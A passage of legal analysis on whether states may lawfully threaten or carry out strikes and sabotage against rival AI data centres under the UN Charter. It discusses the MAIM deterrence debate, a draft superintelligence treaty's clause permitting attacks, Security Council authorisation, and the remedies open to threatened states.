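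Green and Grimal reached this scheme partly because the ordinary test of necessity produces a paradox when applied to threats. Force is necessary only if nothing milder will work, and a threat is milder than force. A state could therefore threaten force only once it was clear that threats would not work. They ask instead whether the threat is a reasonable response and whether an obviously less drastic step, such as mediation, was available. Their clearest example is Margaret Thatcher's demand in 1982 that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands, which it had just invaded, or face removal by force. Hardly any government criticised the demand. A more debatable example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States threatened to use force against ships entering a zone around Cuba. Many governments accepted the threat, although negotiation ended the crisis and an attack on Cuba would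 probably not have been necessary.

They also loosen proportionality, asking only how strong a threat must be to deter. If nothing else would stop a large conventional attack, they would let the victim threaten a nuclear strike, even though carrying it out would probably be disproportionate. Their view contradicts the 1996 test, and no court has adopted it. An adviser should not rely on it to defend a threat that fails the ordinary test.

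Other lawyers have objected on broader grounds. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, in a separate opinion in the 2004 case, was "unconvinced" that non-forcible measures belong under Article 51. Green and Grimal have a good answer for threats, since Article 2(4) bans both threats and force, and an exception to it can naturally cover both. Sturchler warns that governments would abuse a plea of self-defence even more easily for threats than for force. The reply is that governments already threaten one another constantly, and clear conditions would make the worst threats easier to condemn.

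Matthew Myers, writing about deterrence in the *Military Law Review*, would allow a threat even against a remote danger, provided that force would follow only an actual attack. Green and Grimal reject this because a remote danger creates no necessity. Myers seems right, at least for plain deterrence. A government in a calm region that says it would resist an invasion faces no imminent danger, yet nobody thinks it has broken the Charter. The 1996 opinion does not require an attack to be near when the government makes the threat.

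None of these theories justifies a red line against training a model. Myers allows the threatened force only after an actual attack, and the project has attacked nobody. Green and Grimal apply their rule to American threats against Iran over its nuclear programme in the 2000s, and find a breach of Article 2(4) because the danger was at best potential. After the Osiraq strike, Israel also threatened to attack similar installations elsewhere in the region. The General Assembly responded in 1983 that any threat to destroy nuclear facilities, in Iraq or in another country, violates the Charter. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one deals with almost the same kind of threat, against a technical site because of what it might later produce.

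### The dispute over MAIM

Strategists had the same argument in 2025 over MAIM's threats of sabotage. The first substantial criticism came in March from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote its description of threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" in order to rebut it.

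Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that no rival could safely trust its promise not to. They conclude that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and could count as an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage is a proportionate way to keep the balance of power.

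Neither side's wording settles the legal question. RAND's term "unilateral" is no objection to a state that has suffered an armed attack, because self-defence is itself unilateral. Article 51 requires an armed attack, not an "act of war", and without an armed attack there is nothing to measure proportionality against. The fear of domination that Hendrycks and Khoja describe may be entirely reasonable, but it is a fear of what a rival may do with a technology that it has not finished building.

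Some of their answers to other critics also weaken the plea of self-defence. David Abecassis objected that once AI systems begin to improve themselves, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which leaves rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" the project. A state with months to act has time to deliberate and choose its means, so by Webster's standard it may not yet strike. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project as soon as they perceived an imminent threat, and compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Green and Grimal include threats made as part of those efforts among their examples of unlawful threats.

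The claim that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it is hard to reconcile with the duty to report self-defence to the Security Council, because a government that threatens secret sabotage is implying that it will not report it. A missing report does not by itself make self-defence unlawful, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice said that it could suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

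The RAND researchers' practical doubts matter more to a lawyer than their two adjectives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war and points out that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If he is right, a government could never identify the moment when danger became imminent. Jason Ross Arnold adds, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that states can see little of their rivals' AI progress. A state that pleads self-defence has to produce evidence, and a disputed estimate of what a foreign laboratory may achieve next year would be poor evidence of an attack.

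The alternatives to a strike also bear on whether it is necessary. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and harden its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI sector more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued that a race between secretive and heavily hardened projects would invite panic and escalation. They may be right, but a state can strike only as a last resort, and it would be hard to prove that no reasonable alternative exists while well-informed strategists are recommending several.

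Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rules to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and predict that governments will come to accept sabotage in the name of self-preservation. Custom and the accepted meaning of a treaty can both change, but neither has yet changed on this point, so a government that declares a red line today has to defend it under existing law. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. According to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing seems so far to be thinking as MAIM predicts.

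### The argument from a closing window

The best legal case for preventive action relies on the meaning of "imminent", not on the phrase "act of war". In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles on self-defence against terrorist groups. His factors for judging imminence, some of which appear in the law journal *JUSTICE*, include the likely scale of the harm and whether the state will have other opportunities to act effectively. On this approach, an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will come or exactly what form it will take. The test is whether the state is about to lose its last good chance to prevent it.

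A government could apply this to a rival's AI project as follows. The rival means to use superintelligence to disarm its enemies. Once it has the technology, it could disable their defences, including their nuclear forces, without warning, leaving them no chance to respond. Its data centre is exposed now, but within a year it will be better protected, or copies of the finished model will be spread across the country. Diplomacy has failed. If Article 51 required the government to wait until it was attacked, the government could never exercise its right of self-defence.

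This is a serious argument, and a few scholars go further. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) would allow AI built into physical systems to authorise force against grave dangers that are not imminent, a position they call "highly provocative". In 2011, Grimal and another lawyer had ruled out even threatening force against such dangers.

Most lawyers reject the argument because there is usually no evidence that an attack is coming. A closing window affects when a state must act, but it isn't evidence of an attack. Bethlehem required a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack was imminent even for armed groups, many of which had attacked before and said they would do so again. An AI project's ambitions and computing power do not provide that basis.

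States have also heard the closing-window argument before. In 1981 Israel said it had to destroy Osiraq before the reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel had a definite deadline for acting, but its argument persuaded almost no other states.

Either side could also make this argument. If the United States may bomb a Chinese project because it might produce a decisive advantage, China may bomb an American one for the same reason, and each has an incentive to strike first. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* similarly warns of American uses of force in 2026: "Every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available."

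If a government has strong evidence of the first step, such as orders to the rival's armed forces, it can plead anticipatory self-defence, which many lawyers accept, instead of relying on a theory of preventive force. The closing window then helps to show that the strike could not wait. Similarly, a declaration that draws its red line at "preparing to attack us with AI" is much easier to defend than one that draws it at "building AI that could be used to attack us".

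### Threats to punish

A government may instead threaten an armed reprisal, such as destroying a rival's data centre to punish it for stealing a model or breaking into government computers. In its 1996 opinion the International Court of Justice noted that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful", though it said it did not have to examine the question. The General Assembly had already declared in 1970 that states must refrain from reprisals involving force. If carrying out a reprisal would be unlawful, threatening it is also unlawful.

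Self-defence and reprisal differ in purpose, even when they involve the same missile and the same target. Suppose a rival's hackers burn out thousands of chips in one night and then stop. Even if the damage is grave enough to be an armed attack, a strike a month later to punish the rival is a reprisal. A strike to stop a second wave that the hackers are visibly preparing could be self-defence. A declaration that "for every data centre of ours that you destroy, we will destroy one of yours" is therefore unlawful as it stands, because it promises a matching strike whether or not there is still an attack to stop. Governments often describe punishment as defence, and Iran presented its 2026 threats against data centres in the Gulf as a response to attacks on itself. Separate rules on reprisals apply during an armed conflict, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said only that any right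 to such reprisals would be subject to proportionality.

In 2003 the International Court of Justice considered a similar defence of strikes on commercial sites. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another, and argued that the platforms had helped Iran attack shipping. The court did not accept that the strikes were necessary self-defence, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. A government that expects to claim that attacks are coming from a rival's data centre should therefore protest about the site while the attacks are going on, and say what it believes the computers there are doing.

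## Asking whether a treaty or the Security Council can permit the threat

A state may lawfully threaten a strike on a data centre that self-defence does not cover if the Security Council has authorised the strike. Some AI researchers have proposed another source of permission, a treaty in which states agree in advance that others may destroy their AI projects. The Council's power to permit force is settled, so disputes usually concern what a particular resolution allows. It is much less certain that states can give the same permission by treaty.

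### Authorisation by the Security Council

Once the Council has made a finding under Article 39, such as that a threat to the peace exists, it can turn to military action under Article 42. The Charter's drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal, but members never concluded the necessary agreements. The Council has instead relied on willing states, as in Korea in 1950. White and Cryer (1999), in *Unilateral Enforcement of Resolution 687*, accept this practice as lawful, provided that the Council has actually authorized the force. The Council usually does so by permitting states to use "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures".

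A state with authority to use force may also threaten to use it, because under the 1996 test a threat of lawful force is lawful. In July 1994 the Security Council authorised force to remove Haiti's military rulers, so Roscini regards the American threat against their leader, General Cédras, as lawful.

The Council could treat an AI project the same way. It might find that a government's attempt to build superintelligence threatens the peace, order it to stop by a certain date, and authorise members to use all necessary means if it refuses. A member could then lawfully warn that it would bomb the data centre after that date. The member could not rely on the resolution to threaten an earlier strike or the overthrow of the government. The veto makes this unlikely unless the project belongs to a state that none of the five permanent members wants to protect.

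### Threats to enforce an earlier resolution

Governments disagree about whether states may threaten force to make another government obey a Security Council order that does not mention force, such as a hypothetical order to stop training an AI model. They argued about this most fully over Iraq, after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait.

| Resolution | What the Council decided | Did it authorise force? |
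|---|---|---|
| 678 (November 1990) | States helping Kuwait may use "all necessary means" to enforce the Council's resolutions and restore peace in the area | Yes, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait |
| 687 (April 1991) | Ceasefire; Iraq must disarm, and the Council will take any further steps needed | Not in its text |
| 1154 (March 1998) | Further violations would have the "severest consequences" | No, according to most Council members |
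| 1441 (November 2002) | Iraq is in "material breach" of its disarmament duties | Disputed |

In late 1997 Iraq demanded that American members of the UN weapons inspection team leave the country, and it kept inspectors out of its "presidential palaces". The United States and the United Kingdom sent ships and aircraft to the Gulf. On 6 February 1998 they declared that they would use "all necessary measures", the Council's own phrase for force, to make Iraq cooperate. Iraq gave way on 23 February after talks with Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. Because no attack followed at that point, lawyers can judge the threat separately from any use of force.

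The British government argued that Iraq's breach of Resolution 687 had ended the ceasefire and revived Resolution 678. This argument also appears in *The Legal Background on the Use of Force*, a briefing from the American Society of International Law. The Council had never rescinded Resolution 678, and the resolution's words about restoring peace in the area, taken literally, could cover whatever force was needed later.

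White and Cryer reply that the states voting for Resolution 678 understood it as permission only to free Kuwait. On the British reading, the permission would never expire. Coalition governments also claimed no continuing right to use force when the Council adopted the ceasefire. These are good answers, and Council members supported them at the time. When the Council adopted Resolution 1154, Russia said that the text excluded "any hint of automaticity" in the use of force, and most other members took a similar view. In December 1998, after Iraq had again stopped cooperating, the United States and the United Kingdom bombed it for about seventy hours. Six Council members objected that the attack lacked the Council's authority, and only Japan joined the two attackers in openly claiming that existing resolutions allowed it.

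The argument resumed in 2002, when the Council adopted Resolution 1441 by 15 votes to 0. According to ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, the Council found that Iraq was still breaking its duty to disarm and had failed to cooperate with inspectors. The American law professor George Fletcher thought the Council had indirectly supported the American threat of war by adopting it, but warned in *Did the Security Council's Recent Iraq Resolution Violate the U.N. Charter* (2002) that a resolution can be binding and still be illegal. Lord Goldsmith, the British Attorney General, argued in 2003 that Resolutions 678, 687 and 1441 together authorised force. Roscini concludes that the American and British threats before the invasion were lawful only if Goldsmith was right.

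Some governments made a broader claim, that a state may threaten force to support the Council's demands even if it may not yet use force. In February 2003 the British representative told the Council that backing diplomacy with a credible threat "is doing what the United Nations Charter requires of us". State practice gave the claim some support. In 1998 NATO threatened Yugoslavia with air strikes over Kosovo without the Council's authority, and the Council later endorsed the agreements that Yugoslavia had signed under that pressure. And several governments that opposed invading Iraq were content with inspections that only the threat of force had made possible.

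Roscini rejects the claim because a government can welcome the result of a threat without accepting that the threat was lawful. The Non-Aligned Movement and the Arab League both condemned the threats of 2002–03. White and Cryer add that the difficulty of obtaining a resolution does not entitle states to act without one. Their view fits the 1996 opinion, in which the judges made no exception for threats with a good purpose. If the Council ordered a state to shut down a data centre and said nothing about force, a rival that threatened to bomb the site would still breach Article 2(4), unless self-defence applied.

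### A draft treaty that permits strikes

The idea of enforcing an AI treaty by air strikes became widely known in 2023 through a *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky wanted an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, he argued that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MAIM, published two years later, also relies on threatened attacks but does not need a treaty.

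In November 2025 four researchers at the same institute turned the moratorium into a treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Existing models already exceed that limit, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so for now the draft is a private proposal and not a threat against anyone.

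Article XII of the draft, headed "Protective Actions", sets out the permission to attack:

- Any state party may act, and Article XII does not require it to obtain the others' approval first.
- The target may be a state or another actor, such as a company, inside or outside the agreement.
- There must be "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement.
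- The measures range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state should first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The acting state must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change.

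Other parties promise not to retaliate for a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, reviews every action. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring on the offender, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

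This review gives the target little protection. It comes after the strike, and the two states most able to strike would be judging their own conduct. A party can also complain under Article XI, which gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues kept these deadlines short, hoping states would wait for a ruling before attacking. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

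### Whether signatories could agree to strikes on themselves

The best argument for Article XII is that force with a state's consent is not force against that state. Governments regularly invite foreign troops onto their territory, and this is not generally considered a breach of Article 2(4). *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas 2022) collects older authorities who held that a state could also consent in advance by treaty. In a 1903 treaty, for example, Cuba consented to American intervention to preserve Cuban independence. Ian Brownlie still defended advance consent in 1963, well after the Charter came into force. On this view, signing such a treaty is an exercise of sovereignty.

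Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over obligations under other treaties. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against a state that had carried out a Protective Action, the other parties would therefore have to impose them, despite their promise in Article XII of the treaty. Article 103 only determines which obligation a state must follow, so the treaty remains valid.

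A conflict with a peremptory norm is more serious. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude the treaty. Under Article 44, states cannot save the rest of it by removing the offending clause. If Article XII conflicted with a peremptory norm, the limits on training would therefore be void too.

Whether Article XII conflicts with a peremptory norm depends on which bans are peremptory. Roscini thinks the ban on threats as a whole is not peremptory, because a minority of states has defended threats made to enforce the law, but he makes an exception for threats of aggression. His view does little to remove the conflict, because Article XII permits attacks as well as threats. The International Law Commission has called the Charter's ban on using force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory norm.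 Even on the narrower view that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory.

Consent could still remove the conflict if it is genuine at the time of the strike. Suppose a government finds that a company on its territory is secretly training a banned model, cannot stop it, and asks another party to disable the site. The strike would then be lawful with or without Article XII. Article XII matters only if the government objects, perhaps because it disputes the evidence or because a new government has come to power.

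In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not need any particular formality to withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory. A treaty commitment is harder to revoke, because a state must normally follow the treaty's own rules for leaving. But if a state could never withdraw its advance consent to being attacked, signing one treaty would permanently deprive it of the protection of Article 2(4). An adviser should therefore assume that Article XII does not justify a strike on a party that openly refuses it, although lawyers who follow Brownlie would disagree.

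The African Union's founding treaty is a better model. It allows the Union to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide, but only after the Union's Assembly decides to do so. Under Article XII, by contrast, a single state can decide the evidence is good enough and attack before anyone reviews its decision.

### The Cyprus Treaty of Guarantee

States have already fought over a treaty of this kind. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guaranteed its independence and constitution in the Treaty of Guarantee. Article IV required them to consult one another if the treaty was breached. If they could not act together, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the position the treaty had created.

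The treaty does not specify whether "action" includes military action. Kareklas quotes an account, based on interviews with Greek negotiators, that Turkey asked for the word "military". Greece objected that the Charter allowed military action only by decision of the Security Council, if at all, and the negotiators settled on wording that each side could read differently. On 15 July 1974 officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew the president of Cyprus. Turkey invaded five days later and relied on Article IV.

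Opinions on the legal claim were divided. Elihu Lauterpacht, a leading British international lawyer, had advised the Cypriot government in 1964 that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. When Members of Parliament asked the British Foreign Secretary whether the United Kingdom had been entitled to use force, he replied, "I dare say legally we had". On the day of the invasion, the Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention in Cyprus. It did not rule on the treaty, but a guarantor with a clear right to invade could have expected a different response. The Cyprus Mail's *The influence of guarantors in Cyprus talks* (2025) still describes the provision as very controversial.

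A legal opinion on the website of the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs defends the treaty's validity. It concedes that the ban on force is peremptory but argues that the Vienna Convention does not apply retroactively, and that in 1960 lawyers still disputed whether peremptory norms existed. It adds that if a newer norm has since invalidated Article IV, the rest of the treaty could survive. Neither argument would help states that signed the superintelligence agreement today, because the ban is already peremptory.

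Article XII expressly mentions military action, so it lacks the ambiguity of the Cyprus treaty, but its conflict with the Charter is harder to avoid. A court can read "action" to mean diplomacy or sanctions, which keeps the Cyprus treaty lawful. It cannot read a clause about destroying hardware that way, though it might hold that the clause permits only attacks the Charter already allows. The treaty containing the clause would then be valid but would give no new right to attack.

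Cyprus also shows that limits on the purpose of an intervention can fail. Turkey was supposed to act only to restore the 1960 settlement, but its forces advanced further in August 1974, and the island is still divided. Article XII's ban on annexation and permanent occupation would likewise depend on the restraint of the state that had just attacked.

### States that never signed

Consent cannot justify a threat against a country that stayed out of the agreement, the case Yudkowsky described. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them, so such a country cannot be "in violation" of the training limit. If a party to the treaty bombed the country's data centre on a scale that amounted to an armed attack, the country would still have the right to defend itself and ask allies for help, whatever the parties had promised one another.

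Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, saying that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. That is a claim to preventive force, which most states and lawyers reject. As precedents they cite UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. The Security Council imposed the sanctions but authorised none of the attacks. The precedents show that powerful states sometimes attack dangerous programmes, but they give little evidence of a right to do so.

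### The case for saying it openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and a government that knows what will follow a violation has less reason to risk one. Writing the threat down also let them add conditions on when and how a state may act. Both reasons are sensible as policy, and a published list of targets and stopping conditions is safer than a vague warning.

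But the same clarity makes a threat of force easier to prove. If governments ratified Article XII, they would declare in a binding document that they were ready to attack states outside the agreement for training AI models. That is very close to the "stated readiness" to use force that the International Court of Justice described in 1996. The conditions would limit the damage, but a promise to use unlawful force is an unlawful threat, however careful it is.

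The coalition could keep most of the deterrent by making any attack on an unwilling state depend on Security Council authorisation. Scher and colleagues mention that their proposed Executive Council might refer serious cases to the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention provides. A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five permanent members, although any of the other three could block authorisation. Authorisation would also cover attacks on countries that never signed the treaty. Until then, the parties could lawfully declare that they would ask the Security Council to authorise force against a banned project, because they would be threatening to attack only if the attack were lawful.

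## What follows from an unlawful threat

A government that unlawfully threatens to bomb a rival's data centre must end the breach and repair the harm to the rival, as it would after breaking any other rule of international law. The threatened state has few ways to enforce these duties, and striking first is normally unlawful.

### Ending the threat and repairing the harm

According to Roscini, the law of state responsibility requires the threatening state to end a continuing threat, give suitable assurances that it will not repeat it, and make full reparation for any damage. Because a red line is a continuing threat, the government must withdraw it, presumably as publicly as it declared it. A suitable assurance might be a written promise not to attack the rival's AI sites.

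A threat can cause serious losses without an attack. China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1996 scared off about 30 per cent of foreign tourists and investors, and a threatened data centre might lose customers or pay more for insurance. Reparation for such losses depends on proof. Guyana recovered nothing because it could not prove its losses, so an operator should keep evidence that ties each loss to the threat, such as an insurer's letter giving the threat as the reason for a higher premium.

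A threat can also injure a state that was not its target. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a small country unless it closes a foreign company's data centre, and the closure breaches the small country's investment treaty with the company's home state. Under Article 18 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the threatening government is responsible to the home state for the breach it forced if it knew the relevant facts. The small country may escape responsibility if it had no real choice.

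Officials who make the threat do not face international prosecution for it. At Nuremberg the judges treated Germany's threats against Austria and Czechoslovakia only as evidence of a plan to wage war. In 2010 the member states of the International Criminal Court adopted a definition of aggression that covers planning and preparation but does not mention threats.

### What the threatened state may do by itself

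The simplest responses are unfriendly but lawful acts, known as retorsion. A threatened government may recall its ambassador, expel diplomats or stop selling the other state advanced chips, as long as no trade agreement requires it to sell them.

The threatened state may also take countermeasures, which would otherwise breach its obligations to the threatening state. It might, for example, suspend an agreement on scientific cooperation. Under the Commission's articles, it must normally first demand that the threat stop and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must end when the threat ends. A limited cyber operation could probably qualify, provided it does not amount to force. If the threatening state has planted code in a data centre's cooling controls, the threatened state might disable the foreign server that operates the code, even if entering that server would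 otherwise violate the other state's sovereignty.

Some states respond to threats by leaving a treaty. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, blaming Team Spirit, an annual military exercise by the United States and South Korea. It suspended the withdrawal, then went ahead in January 2003, saying that the United States was threatening it with a blockade and a preventive nuclear attack. North Korea relied on the treaty's exit clause, not on a general right to leave a treaty when threatened. A state that expects threats against its AI projects should therefore want an exit clause in any agreement that limits those projects.

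Kleczkowska concludes that a threatened state may also mobilise its forces, import arms and invite foreign troops, provided it keeps these preparations on its own territory and does not itself threaten or use force unlawfully. A government could therefore put air defences around a threatened data centre or ask an ally to station them there. When Iraq moved armoured troops towards Kuwait in 1994, the United States, the United Kingdom and France sent forces to the Gulf at Kuwait's request and said they would resist an invasion.

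Roscini also argues that a threatened state may respond with a threat of its own. The Commission's articles forbid countermeasures that involve the threat of force, but he thinks the drafters had other cases in mind, such as a state that threatens war over a broken trade treaty. His conclusion is sound only for defensive threats. A government may threaten to strike the launch site if its data centre is bombed, because that strike could be lawful self-defence, but it may not threaten to bomb a foreign data centre in retaliation for a threat against its own.

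A threat is not an armed attack, and in 1989 the International Law Commission said that a threat of aggression does not entitle the target to use force in self-defence. Uganda kept troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998, partly to guard against what its military leaders called "irresponsible threats of invasion". In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's actions, the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not permit force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits. The United States had taken a similar view in the Cuban missile crisis. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later wrote that "armed attack" should not cover "threatening deployments or demonstrations that do not have imminent attack as their purpose".

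A threat can still be evidence that an attack is imminent, though it would not be enough on its own to justify a strike. If the threatening state is also fuelling missiles and evacuating its embassy, a lawyer who accepts anticipatory force could defend a strike on the missiles.

### Complaining to the United Nations

The Security Council can respond to a threat of force even if it does not find a threat to the peace. Under Article 34 of the Charter, it can investigate, which would be useful if the two governments disagreed about whether someone had planted malicious code in a data centre. It can also recommend a way to settle the dispute. If it does find a threat to the peace, it can use its Chapter VII powers.

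Kleczkowska finds that threatened states seldom ask for any of this. They usually ask the Council to circulate their letter, hold a meeting or condemn the threat, without naming the powers they want it to use. The Council has passed few resolutions that specifically condemn threats. Two of them, from 1973 and 1977, condemned threats by the white-minority regime in Southern Rhodesia against Zambia and Botswana respectively. Sturchler, whom Kleczkowska quotes, wrote in 2007 that the Council had never imposed formal sanctions in response to a threat of force under Article 2(4).

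A government threatened by a permanent member of the Security Council, or by a close ally of one, may do better in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can only make recommendations, but it can repeat them. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981. Each year from then until 1984, the Assembly criticised Israel's threats to repeat such attacks, and from 1982 it demanded that Israel withdraw them. The Secretary-General can also mediate. In December 1985 Lesotho asked him to use his good offices to stop an attack that it said South Africa had threatened and planned.

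### Finding a court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it generally, so a state that either of them threatened would need a treaty giving the Court power over the dispute. Few such treaties deal with force. When Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Yugoslavia in 1993, it accused Yugoslavia of threatening force, but the Court's jurisdiction rested on the Genocide Convention, and Bosnia did not pursue the accusation.

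Other claims have ended without a ruling on threats for different reasons. Libya and the United States agreed in 2003 to drop the Lockerbie case, in which Libya had complained of threats. In 2015 the Court found that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty and saw no need to decide whether it had also threatened force. In 2016 the Court refused to hear Nicaragua's claim that Colombia had threatened it, because the two governments had no dispute about threats when Nicaragua filed the case. Before suing over a threat to its AI project, a government should therefore send a written protest that mentions Article 2(4) and give the other side time to reject it.

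Guyana brought its case to a tribunal under the Law of the Sea Convention, but that route is open to challenge and would not help with a data centre on land. The remaining possibility is an advisory opinion, which the General Assembly can request by vote, as it did on nuclear weapons, without the consent of the state that made the threat. The opinion would not bind that state, but the state would find it harder to maintain that its red line was lawful.

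### An AI agreement signed under threat of sabotage

An unlawful threat has its most drastic legal effect when it succeeds in producing a treaty. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty procured by a threat or use of force contrary to the Charter's principles. In the classic example, which predates the Convention, President Hácha of Czechoslovakia signed an agreement in March 1939 creating a German protectorate over Bohemia and Moravia after the Nazis had threatened to bomb Prague.

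The United States has never ratified the Convention, but that would not easily exempt it from this rule. In 1973, before the Convention took effect, the International Court of Justice said there could be "little doubt" that an agreement made under the threat or use of force was void under contemporary international law. Iceland had suggested that it accepted a 1961 fisheries agreement with the United Kingdom under duress. The Court found too little evidence of this, so the agreement stood.

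A treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force is void, and the victim cannot confirm it later. Otherwise, the threatening state could use a second threat to extract the confirmation. If the victim likes the terms, it must freely negotiate a new treaty. If the agreement limited training runs, the coerced state would be released from every limit, including the ones it thought reasonable. It could also ask for the return of any chips it had handed over, while the state that coerced it would have no equivalent right. If many countries had joined the agreement, it would probably continue among the others.

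Whether Article 52 applies to an AI agreement depends on what the rival threatened and why the government signed.

| What happened | Is the agreement void? |
|---|---|
| A rival threatened to bomb a data centre unless the government signed | Yes, if the threat procured the signature |
| A rival threatened to burn out the chips by cyberattack | Probably, because the damage resembles that of a bombing |
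| A rival threatened to corrupt training runs | Probably not, because the threatened act is very probably not force |
| A rival threatened to cut off chip supplies | No, because Article 52 covers only armed force |
| The Security Council had authorised force against the project | No, if the threat stayed within the authorisation |
| A rival threatened force after signature, to make the government comply | Probably not, because no threat procured the signature |

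The Security Council row is based on Haiti, whose provisional president signed an agreement in September 1994 to restore the elected government while the United States was threatening to invade. Roscini argues that the agreement is valid because the Council had authorised force. The last row is less certain. Libya argued in the Lockerbie case that Article 52 also covers threats about how a state carries out a treaty, but the article refers only to a treaty's conclusion.

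Causation is the hardest condition to prove. The United States and Iran settled the Tehran hostage crisis in 1981 while Iran still held American diplomats, yet the American lawyer Oscar Schachter thought the agreements were valid because each side had something the other wanted. In 1998 Iraq agreed to readmit weapons inspectors under threat of American and British air strikes, but its deputy prime minister credited the UN Secretary-General's diplomacy. Governments would have similarly mixed motives for most AI agreements. A government might accept limits both because it feared sabotage and because its rival accepted the same limits.

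If each side's general fear of sabotage were enough to void a treaty, rivals that followed the MAIM plan could never sign a valid AI agreement. The German lawyer Michael Bothe offered a narrower test, under which the threat must be "directly intended to bring about the treaty". Under that test, two governments that fear each other's sabotage can still negotiate a binding agreement, but the agreement is void if one of them says, "Sign by Friday or we will destroy the site."

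The procedure favours the stronger side. The victim must notify the other parties that it regards the treaty as void and normally give them at least three months to object. If any party objects, the Convention provides for conciliation but does not guarantee a binding court ruling. Outside states cannot invoke Article 52 on the victim's behalf, and a government still under threat may not dare to invoke it itself. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein would let any competent court or tribunal recognise such a treaty as void even if the victim has stayed silent.

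Powerful states can also ignore an agreement's invalidity. In June 1999 Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo after weeks of NATO bombing. Roscini considers the withdrawal agreement void because NATO had neither a claim of self-defence nor the Security Council's authority. The Council nevertheless endorsed the settlement the next day, and China, which had condemned the bombing, let the resolution pass because Yugoslavia had consented.

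### How often states protest

Roscini's survey, which runs to April 2007, covers what the threatening state said in its defence, whether the victim protested and how other states and international organisations reacted. He gives no total for the cases. His main finding is that protest is more common than lawyers assume, and that it usually comes when time passes between the threat and the attack or when no attack follows. If war breaks out quickly, governments condemn the war rather than the threat. He also finds that no state had claimed that the ban had lapsed, and that accused governments instead deny making a threat or invoke an exception.

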